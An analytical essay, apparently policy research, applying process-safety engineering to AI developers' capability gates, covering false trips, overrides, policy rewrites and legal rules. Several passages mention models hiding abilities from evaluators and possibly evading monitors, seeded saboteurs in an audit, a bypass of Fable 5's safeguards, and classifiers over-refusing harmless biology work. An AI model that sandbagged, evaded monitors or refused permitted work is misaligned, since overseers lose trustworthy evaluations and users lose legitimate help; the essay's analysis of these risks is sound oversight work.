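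None of these methods is reliable enough to clear a model on its own. Retraining needs tasks with known answers, a forecast can miss a sudden jump, and interpretability tools may overlook the relevant activity. But they fail for different reasons than ordinary tests do, so they are valuable as a second source of evidence. If a developer had strong evidence that its models don't hide their abilities, outside evaluators would be the top priority.

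Outside evaluators need a version of the model without refusals, permission to retrain it, enough computing power and full transcripts. They also need access to the developer's harness and the freedom to use their own. If they use only the developer's, its faults will affect their results too, and without it they may elicit less of the model's capability. Running some tasks in both harnesses would reveal either problem.

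Anthropic already uses outside evaluators for some decisions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks alongside five cyber evaluations of its own. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described METR's external findings as consistent with its own assessment. The value of such agreement depends on how much access the evaluator had. METR had access to non-public data when it raised its doubts about the automated-research threshold. An outside evaluator that can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the company's adds information that another internal test might not.

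Separate internal teams are cheaper and can start earlier. Each team should choose its own prompts, write its own grading code and record its result before seeing the other's. The developer should also keep the model under test away from the code that tests it, and have an older model or a person make any repairs. But the teams still answer to the same managers and may work from the same description of the threat. If that description leaves out a danger, both teams' tests will too, much as the coding agents made errors on the same ambiguous specification.

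Using different types of evidence ranks last among the defences because one team could still run the benchmark, the red-team exercise and the laboratory study, all on a model that refuses the tasks throughout. It works best in combination with the other defences. Hauge and colleagues note that measuring a liquid's level by two different principles can help when its density and composition vary, but that diversity helps less with valves and pressure transmitters. They also warn that technicians become less familiar with each device when a plant has many kinds. An evaluation team that uses an unusual tool once a year may likewise make mistakes with it.

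If the invented developer halved β from 0.3 to 0.15, two channels would miss 0.03 + 0.17² ≈ 0.06 of dangerous models, about the same as three channels at the original β. The false-trip rate would stay at 0.19 with two channels, while adding a third channel would raise it to 0.27.

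## What false trips cost and why they lead to bypasses

The invented developer's gate has two channels, either of which can trip it, and it trips on 19 per cent of harmless models. At four harmless models a year, that is a false trip about every 16 months. Process engineers have to limit false trips as well as misses. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum false-trip rate for every safety function, although it gives no formula for calculating the rate.

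*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives three reasons for limiting false trips. A false trip stops production. People then have to investigate and restart the plant, which gives them chances to make mistakes. And if a safety function trips falsely too often, operators stop trusting it and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Hauge and colleagues add that a shutdown can force a plant to burn off gas, and that restarting has its own hazards. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives an example cost scale with six levels, from 100,000 to 50 million euros per false trip.

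Ye also derives the missing formulas. If each switch sends a false signal s times a year, two switches that can each close the valve cause 2s false trips a year, and three cause 3s. When two of three have to agree, the rate is

6(1 − β)²s²D + βs,

where D is the time needed to repair a switch, in years, and β is the share of false signals with a common cause. With one false signal per switch every ten years, a β of 10 per cent and repairs within a day, the plant has one false trip in about a century. The rate is so low because technicians repair a broken switch before a second one fails. A capability gate gets less from this kind of voting, because every channel has to judge every harmless model and can be wrong each time.

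### How people respond to false alarms

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged faulty containers, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to rework each one while doing mental arithmetic. In every condition, the alarm caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10 to 90 per cent by changing how many containers were faulty.

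Students whose alarms were true 70 or 90 per cent of the time responded to almost all of them. Those whose alarms were true only 10 per cent of the time responded to about 16 per cent. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms.

An earlier experiment found the same tendency but a different strategy. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms.

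Neither experiment closely resembles a gate. The students responded to a stream of alarms with only a small payment at stake, whereas a gate trips a few times a year and its decision makers have days to think. The results apply better to staff who answer alerts from AI monitors, such as the OpenAI teams that have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false. When Manzey and colleagues let students check each alarm against other data in a later experiment, the students ignored far fewer alarms. Staff should therefore get the evidence behind each alert.

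The share of a gate's trips that are true depends on how common dangerous models are, as well as on how accurate the gate is. The invented developer's gate misses 8 per cent of dangerous models. It trips correctly 1.84 times a year and falsely 0.76 times, so about 71 per cent of its trips are true. If only one model in twelve were dangerous, that share would fall to about 31 per cent. The developer's staff might then lose faith in the gate, even though it worked as well as before.

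### What a trip costs an AI developer

Astra was above the threshold, so the trip that held it in August 2026 was correct. The costs of that hold still indicate what a false trip would cost, because a developer pays for the same delays until it finds out that the model is harmless.

OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It paused training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, not because of the gate. The trip itself delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

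OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the compute used for the inference (running a model) being monitored. If agents use 100 units of compute, the monitors use about 20 more, though the share varies a lot between workloads. At the estimated rate, a cluster running only monitored inference and its monitors would use about a sixth of its capacity for monitoring, and a cluster that also did other work would use less. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates the share by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster.

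The trip didn't cause most of this monitoring either, because OpenAI's rule for evaluations and reinforcement learning also covers less capable models. The trip extended monitoring to all other internal use of Astra with tools. At release, OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

False trips can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that they would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. The limits on Astra also prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to find their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, so attackers may find them first.

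### How often safeguards block harmless work

OpenAI did not give a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, with its warning. Anthropic has published more about Claude Fable 5. When it released the model in June 2026, it said that the safeguards passed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes correct interventions, and because it is an average over all users, it doesn't show how often this happens to biologists.

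Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. In August it retrained the classifier and cut these fallbacks by about 85 per cent. If the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, at least that share of the original fallbacks was unnecessary.

Classifiers make more mistakes on difficult questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier set of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one general benchmark, but 26 per cent of those in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

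*BioFirewall* (2026) measured both kinds of error by asking Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins.

| Model | Refused to screen toxins | Refused to screen harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, while the difference in how often they refused toxins was within the margin of error. A developer can therefore sometimes greatly reduce false positives without letting more dangerous sequences through. But these results come from one screening task, and a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a toxin.

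### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold, given all the evidence. Let C be the cost of a false trip and H the harm of a miss. Tripping is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. The expected cost of passing the model is pH. The gate should trip when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H).

H should be the harm that a trip would have prevented, minus the cost of a correct trip, so that C excludes that cost.

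If a false trip costs the invented developer 100 million dollars and a miss does 10 billion dollars of harm, the break-even probability is 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1 per cent. If a false trip costs a billion dollars, it is about 9 per cent. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a wrong response carried the same penalty whether the alarm was true or false, so the break-even was 50 per cent. Students who ignored alarms that were mostly false were maximising their scores, but the same habit would be disastrous at a gate.

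One per cent is a demanding standard. A third of the developer's models are dangerous, and its two-channel gate misses 8 per cent of those and clears 81 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore

(1/3 × 0.08) / (1/3 × 0.08 + 2/3 × 0.81) ≈ 4.7 per cent.

Under the break-even rule, the developer should hold or restrict even models that pass. Releasing a passing model without restrictions would be justified only if the gate missed fewer than about 1.6 per cent of dangerous models, or if a false trip cost more than about 490 million dollars.

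A false trip costs more if it makes people distrust the gate. Suppose each false trip makes decision makers one percentage point more likely to override the next correct one. That adds 1 per cent of 10 billion dollars, or 100 million dollars, to C, which doubles it and raises the break-even to about 2 per cent. The one-point figure is a guess, but the example shows why even a developer that cares only about safety should count future bypasses as a cost of false trips.

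The rule is less useful for the worst dangers. If a miss could cause 10 trillion dollars of harm, the break-even probability falls to 0.001 per cent, and no existing evaluation can show that the actual probability is that low. The rule then always favours tripping, so the developer needs a safe state it can afford to stay in.

### Whose costs count

A developer that applies the rule using only its own costs will trip the gate too rarely if others bear most of the harm. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the hypothetical developer only 1 billion of the 10 billion dollars, its private break-even is about 9 per cent instead of 1. The model that passed with a 4.7 per cent chance of being dangerous falls between the two, so the company could expect to gain from releasing it even though everyone else could expect to lose.

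When a false trip causes a hold and customers move to a rival, the developer loses sales, but society loses little if the rival's model does the same work safely. If the rival is careless, the hold may increase the danger. Anthropic has used this argument against pausing unilaterally.

Society can also lose more than the developer from a false trip. The developer's accounts don't include a medicine discovered later because of a hold, or a hospital break-in that a better model could have prevented. A regulator that counted only the developer's lost sales would underestimate C in biology and cybersecurity. The difference between society's H and the developer's is probably larger for catastrophic risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

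### Making false trips cheaper

**Graded responses** restrict the dangerous use and leave the rest of the model available. Blocking biology uses let Anthropic release Fable 5 for other work instead of holding it back for what it estimated would be weeks or months. The risk is that the developer restricts the wrong uses or that users get around the restriction. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by having its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. A minor bypass may then reach only those requests. Anthropic kept a wide margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, although the model had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

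A developer also has to be able to apply the restriction quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. The company says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which would make this much like a false trip, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags routine coding more often.

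Hidden restrictions create a different kind of distrust. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's limits on helping to develop frontier language models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible.

**A quick second test** can lift a false trip before it causes much disruption. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery where engineers used a simulation to show that one trip could safely be delayed for a set time. The delay gave the ordinary controls a chance to correct a less severe fault without shutting down the steam plant. An AI developer usually can't calculate a safe delay, so it should hold the model first and retest it during the hold. If the retest deadline passes without a clear result, the hold continues.

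If the second test can veto the first, the gate becomes a two-out-of-two vote and its miss rate rises. A second test should therefore lift a hold only if it also explains the first result, for example by showing that the answers had leaked.

**Limited release** gives the model to the people who would lose most from a hold. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals looser biology safeguards. Small organisations that need the model may be left out, and attackers may gain access through stolen accounts. Each expansion of the group should go through the gate again, because it makes the release less limited.

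**Safeguards built in advance** save the most when the gate trips often. If they cut the cost of a false trip from 100 million dollars to 5 million, the invented developer saves about 72 million a year at 0.76 false trips a year. That saving alone justifies spending up to the same amount each year to keep them ready, without counting any benefit from correct trips. If the developer also leaves them on for models that pass, they reduce the harm from a miss after the gate has cleared the model, which none of the other three methods does.

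The developer then pays for monitoring even when a model is harmless, and the model's users put up with false positives every day. The safeguards may also be weaker than they look. If staff start to treat trips as harmless because the safeguards are ready, they may stop checking whether the safeguards work.

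## Who may override or rewrite the gate

Every plant sometimes runs with a safety function switched off, which engineers call a bypass. A technician can't replace the petrol tank's float switch while it controls the valve, and an operator starting a pump has to suspend the low-flow trip until the flow builds up. The equivalent at an AI developer is an override, a decision to proceed even though the gate has tripped or is out of service. Launch dates and lost sales make requests for overrides almost certain, so the developer should decide how to handle them before the first one arrives.

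IEC 61511 allows bypasses, but it requires authorisation, a maximum duration and measures that keep the plant safe in the meantime. A well-run site usually sets six conditions:

- a written reason
- approval by a named person who is not responsible for production
- substitute protection, such as an operator watching the tank, in place before the bypass begins
- a time limit, often a single shift
- a visible record, with a warning in the control room and an entry in a log that each shift hands to the next
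- automatic return to service when the time runs out

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, after operators bypassed a safety interlock. Two workers died. The operators were restarting a unit after a long shutdown. The vessel was used to destroy leftover pesticide by heating it in solvent. The interlock automatically kept pesticide out until the vessel held clean solvent at a minimum temperature, so that the pesticide would break down as it arrived. The heater had trouble reaching that temperature, and operators had routinely bypassed the interlock to work around the problem. This time, pesticide built up in the vessel, reacted violently and burst it. In its 2011 report, the US Chemical Safety Board named the deliberate override as a principal cause.

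A proof test of the interlock would not have prevented this, because operators could bypass even an interlock that worked perfectly. The repeated bypasses were the warning. When staff keep switching off a safeguard for the same reason, managers should deal with that reason, which here was the heater.

### Why overrides can matter more than better tests

Suppose the invented developer improves its gate until it misses only 5 per cent of dangerous models. Managers then override one in ten of its correct trips without adding the missing safeguards. Of every 100 dangerous models, 5 pass unnoticed. The gate catches the other 95, and managers let 9.5 of those through, which makes 14.5 per cent in total. If m is the miss rate and o is the share of correct trips that managers override,

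share let through = m + (1 − m)o.

| Change to the gate (all figures invented) | Misses | Overrides | Dangerous models let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Halve the misses | 2.5% | 10% | 12.25% |
| Make the tests perfect | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Halve the overrides | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Stop the overrides | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Halving the overrides helps slightly more than making the tests perfect, and is far easier. With two dangerous models a year, the gate would let one through every ten years on average without overrides, and about every three and a half years with them. The failure rate with overrides would be too high even for SIL 1.

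At the false-trip rate given earlier, about 71 per cent of this gate's trips are correct, so an override chosen at random would usually release a dangerous model. People usually defend overrides as a way to lift false trips, but managers can identify those trips better than chance only if they have evidence the gate didn't use. In that case, they should put the new evidence through the gate. If a repaired test clears the model, the hold ends without an override.

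### Three routes round a gate

A developer can also get a model past the gate without overriding any decision. It can redefine the threshold or the required safeguard shortly before a model reaches the threshold, or rewrite the policy so that crossing the threshold no longer requires a hold. In the petrol tank example, an override would be holding the valve open for one delivery. Redefining the threshold would be raising the float switch as the petrol approached it, and rewriting the policy would be removing the rule that the valve must shut when the tank is full.

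When someone overrides the gate, one model gets through and the log records both the trip and the override. If someone instead loosens the threshold or policy, every later model of the same kind can get through, and the log may show no trips.

Some changes to a gate are improvements, but a change deserves more suspicion if it loosens a requirement that a model is about to trigger, especially if the developer's reason is the burden of complying rather than new evidence about the danger.

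### Changes made close to the line

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed elicitation. It also found that the evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict that buffer with confidence. Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic published the lapses itself, but it dealt with the late evaluations partly by relaxing the deadline.

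The May 2025 change was made much closer to a launch decision. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the standard. The company called the revision minor and recorded it in the policy's changelog.

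Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0 at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people thought the standard should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had a lower bar in mind. He considers the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available. He also thinks the company probably met the lower bar even without its limits on data leaving its systems, which had taken much of the effort.

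The amendment may therefore have recorded what many staff already believed. Even so, it settled a dispute over a safety requirement in favor of the easier version, about a week before the company had to meet it. The same change six months earlier would have raised much less doubt.

Something similar happened in February 2026, when Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research. Two weeks earlier, on the 10th, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. A model that crossed it would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to producing one. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage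 by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same topics.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves out its strictest standard, the one for models with Critical cyber capability. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When Astra triggered the gate in August 2026, OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. This is consistent with the framework only if the new controls were the missing standard. In that case, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it at nearly the same time.

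### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

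Like a plant bypass, the clause has a defined trigger, a public record and a minimum level of protection. But it has no time limit, and the old safeguards don't automatically return if the rival improves. The minimum also depends on the least careful company, so if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective than the rival.

The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition. Also, if five companies in turn each decide that a 5 per cent increase in overall risk isn't meaningful, together they raise it by about 28 per cent.

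Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI never uses the clause. Its advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy already had an exception of this kind. A footnote allowed weaker restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to apply whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

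Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not keep up. The new version also turned protection of the weights against state attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry and removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause alone. The company did not lower the safeguards it already had.

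Anthropic's main argument is the earlier one about careless rivals. Karnofsky adds a practical one. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf.

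He also argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic with little visible public benefit, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below those thresholds. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls.

Critics regard the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Others argue that a company has not committed to pausing if it can drop the commitment once it becomes expensive. They also say that people chose jobs and supported Anthropic because they believed the commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for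 the impression that it had bound itself.

Anthropic could instead have waited until it needed the exception and then used it openly. Karnofsky rejects this because it would have left staff with two incompatible plans. He also fears it would have taught other companies that they can drop commitments as soon as those become inconvenient.

According to GovAI, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it and explain why. GovAI prefers the third, but still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have drawn more scrutiny than a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead. GovAI was less worried than some critics, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

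The critics are right that such a promise is not a gate. A plant engineer would give a shutdown system no credit in a risk calculation if operators could disconnect it whenever a shutdown was expensive. But by that standard the old promise also deserved little credit, and version 3.0 mostly made its weakness explicit.

Karnofsky's point about the pressure on a company's assessors is a good reason to have an outside body judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the pause. Either change would reduce the pressure, but removing the pause would do so only by making the assessors' answer matter less.

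He also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's hold on Astra six months later is a partial counterexample. The company stopped some work because of its framework, before it had proof of the danger, but the hold lasted only weeks.

### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Later versions did not restore the promise. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic still promises a delay if it has a clear lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant.

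The new policy had its first serious test on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. That threshold is close to the old policy's highest research threshold, which Karnofsky reads as one that would have required a pause or slowdown. The new policy instead calls for measures such as security research, alignment assessments and comprehensive records of AI development that the company can search for threats. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

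Both sides can cite this as support. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once a finding had less drastic consequences, and Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected, without waiting for its current models to demonstrate it. The policy may not deserve all the credit, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such findings. Critics can point out that the finding did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

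Anthropic did voluntarily slow down later that month. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, in addition to the six-week training delay mentioned earlier, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research to make future models more capable.

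Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The 14-day wait is the measure most like a plant rule, because it applies even if no one has shown that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. The other measures can end whenever the people who chose them change their minds.

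Those people now also answer to new shareholders. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised more than $81 billion. The day before the listing, their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led a public statement about the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it.

### Rules for an AI gate

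The invented developer could adapt the six plant conditions as follows. Whoever wants an override writes down which test tripped the gate, why the model should proceed anyway and what could happen if the test result is correct. The chief executive may ask for an override, but only a named member of the board's safety committee whose pay does not depend on the launch can grant one.

Substitute protections, such as limiting access to a small group of vetted users and live monitoring, must be working before the override begins. The override lasts 30 days, after which the deployment system automatically withdraws the model unless the approver has signed again. Everyone who works on the gate and an outside evaluator can see the log.

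These rules work only for decisions that the developer can reverse. It can't take back published weights, so it should never use an override to publish them.

The same outside approver should also have to agree to any loosening of a threshold or policy, and the looser rule should not apply to a model already in training. A stricter rule can take effect at once. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the old wording.

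The developer should also publish its override rate each year and include that rate when calculating the gate's reliability. Three overrides for the same reason in one year would be a sign that a test or safeguard needs repair.

The two companies' current policies meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Risk Report explains why benefits justify the risks | Company documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning |
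| Approver outside production | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and trust must also approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Leadership decides; a board committee oversees |
| Substitute protection | Existing weapons safeguards stay; no general rule for overrides | Under the rival clause, more protection than the rival has |
| Time limit and automatic return | No general rule | None in the rival clause |
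| Visible record | Notes deviations from described safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report | Public acknowledgement if it uses the rival clause |
| Policy changes | Board approves after consulting the trust; publication no later than the day they take effect | Published change log |

Anthropic has the better rule for approval. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks from other developers, its chief executive can't approve the Risk Report without the board and the trust. It also commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. But a temporary deviation from its safeguards could end months before it appears in the next Risk Report. GovAI suggested that the company could also require board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level.

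### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the response. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

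New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this ban with duties similar to California's, including a duty to follow a published framework. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

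Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. When they update their safety frameworks, they must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

| Route round the gate | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
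| Override a decision | A violation if it breaks the published framework | A violation if it breaks the published framework | Breaks the commitment if the risk is unacceptable under the company's criteria |
| Loosen a threshold or rewrite the policy | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days | Similar to California | Allowed, with reasons, but the framework must remain adequate |
| Required approver outside the company | None | None | None |

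The two state laws are stricter about overrides than rewrites. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework risks a penalty, though a vague framework is harder to breach than a precise one. If the developer loosens the framework first, it can release the same model legally and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies only the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. A company might therefore weaken its better-known policy without changing the document it relies on for compliance. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring companies to give notice before loosening a framework and to keep applying the old version to any model already in training.

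## How reliable the gate must be, and how much testing can show

Even if nobody can override a gate or rewrite it at will, it will still miss some dangerous models, so its developer has to decide how many misses to tolerate. Process engineers use layer of protection analysis to work out how reliable a safety function must be. They start with the highest accident rate they will accept, estimate how often the plant will need protection, and account for every other safeguard that could prevent the accident. The safety function must provide the remaining risk reduction.

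Suppose the owner of the petrol tank will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The ordinary controls let the level rise too far once in ten years. A separate alarm then prompts an operator to close a hand valve, and this fails one time in ten. Without a shutdown system, the tank would overflow once in a hundred years, so the shutdown system has to cut the rate by another factor of 100. In general,

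required PFD = tolerable accident rate / (demand rate × PFDs of the other layers).

Here the required PFD is 0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01. The shutdown system described earlier had a PFD of 0.031, which is about three times too high. The alarm can be credited only if it has its own sensor. If it shared the gauge with the ordinary controls, a stuck gauge would both cause the demand and silence the alarm.

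### A target for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer decides that its models should cause serious harm no more than once in a hundred years, and pessimistically assumes that every miss causes such harm. With two demands a year, a gate that misses 5 per cent of dangerous models would miss one every ten years on average. To meet the target, the miss rate can be at most 0.01 / 2 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, which is in the SIL 2 band.

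The developer's two-channel gate misses 8 per cent of dangerous models, and the target is 0.5 per cent. If the channels still shared 30 per cent of their failures, each could miss only 1.6 per cent of dangerous models, instead of the current 20 per cent, for the pair to meet the target. Overrides count against the same target, so even with perfect tests, managers could override no more than one correct trip in 200. At two correct trips a year, that is one override in a century.

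Other safeguards can reduce how reliable the gate must be. If classifiers and monitors stay on for models that pass, and stop nine in ten of the harms that would follow a miss, the gate can have a miss rate of 5 per cent. But a model that hides its ability from evaluators may also evade monitors. If so, the safeguards would stop fewer than nine in ten of those harms, and a 5 per cent miss rate would be too high.

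The tolerable rate is a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites limits from two other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The invented target looks lax beside these figures, though most misses would probably not kill anyone. The target also covers only one company, so if five developers each met it exactly, the public would face one such event every twenty years on average. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits.

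### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a gate misses a fraction p of dangerous models. If the trials are independent, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below p, the developer needs enough clean trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this gives 28.4, so the developer needs 29 trials. For small p, it needs roughly 3/p trials. The last column assumes the developer sends one seeded model through the gate alongside each of its six real models every year.

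| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no misses | Time at six trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 years |
| 5% | 59 | 10 years |
| 1% | 299 | 50 years |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 years |

If there is one miss, the developer would need 46 trials instead of 29 at the 10 per cent level, and about 950 instead of 598 at the 0.5 per cent level.

A gate that meets the target can also fail the test. If the true miss rate were 0.25 per cent, half the target rate, the gate would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 598 trials without a miss. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to miss fewer than one in 5,000 dangerous models.

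In Anthropic's pre-deployment audit, the auditor exposed all three saboteurs. Even if those three were a fair sample of dangerous models, catching them all would rule out only miss rates above 63 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of a single model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. The paper proposes that a model should trigger stronger safeguards when the lower end of this interval is above zero. A single success is enough to meet that condition, but a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. A gate that requires evidence that a model is below the threshold should therefore use the upper end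 of the interval.

### Why seeded models make weak trials

The formula requires independent trials, but seeded models tend to resemble each other. Suppose the invented developer gets its 598 trials by running 20 seeded models about 30 times each. If the gate either always catches a given model or always misses it, the developer has only 20 independent trials, which support a claim that the miss rate is at most 14 per cent. Using the same base model or the same method of hiding an ability for many seeded models also reduces the number of independent trials.

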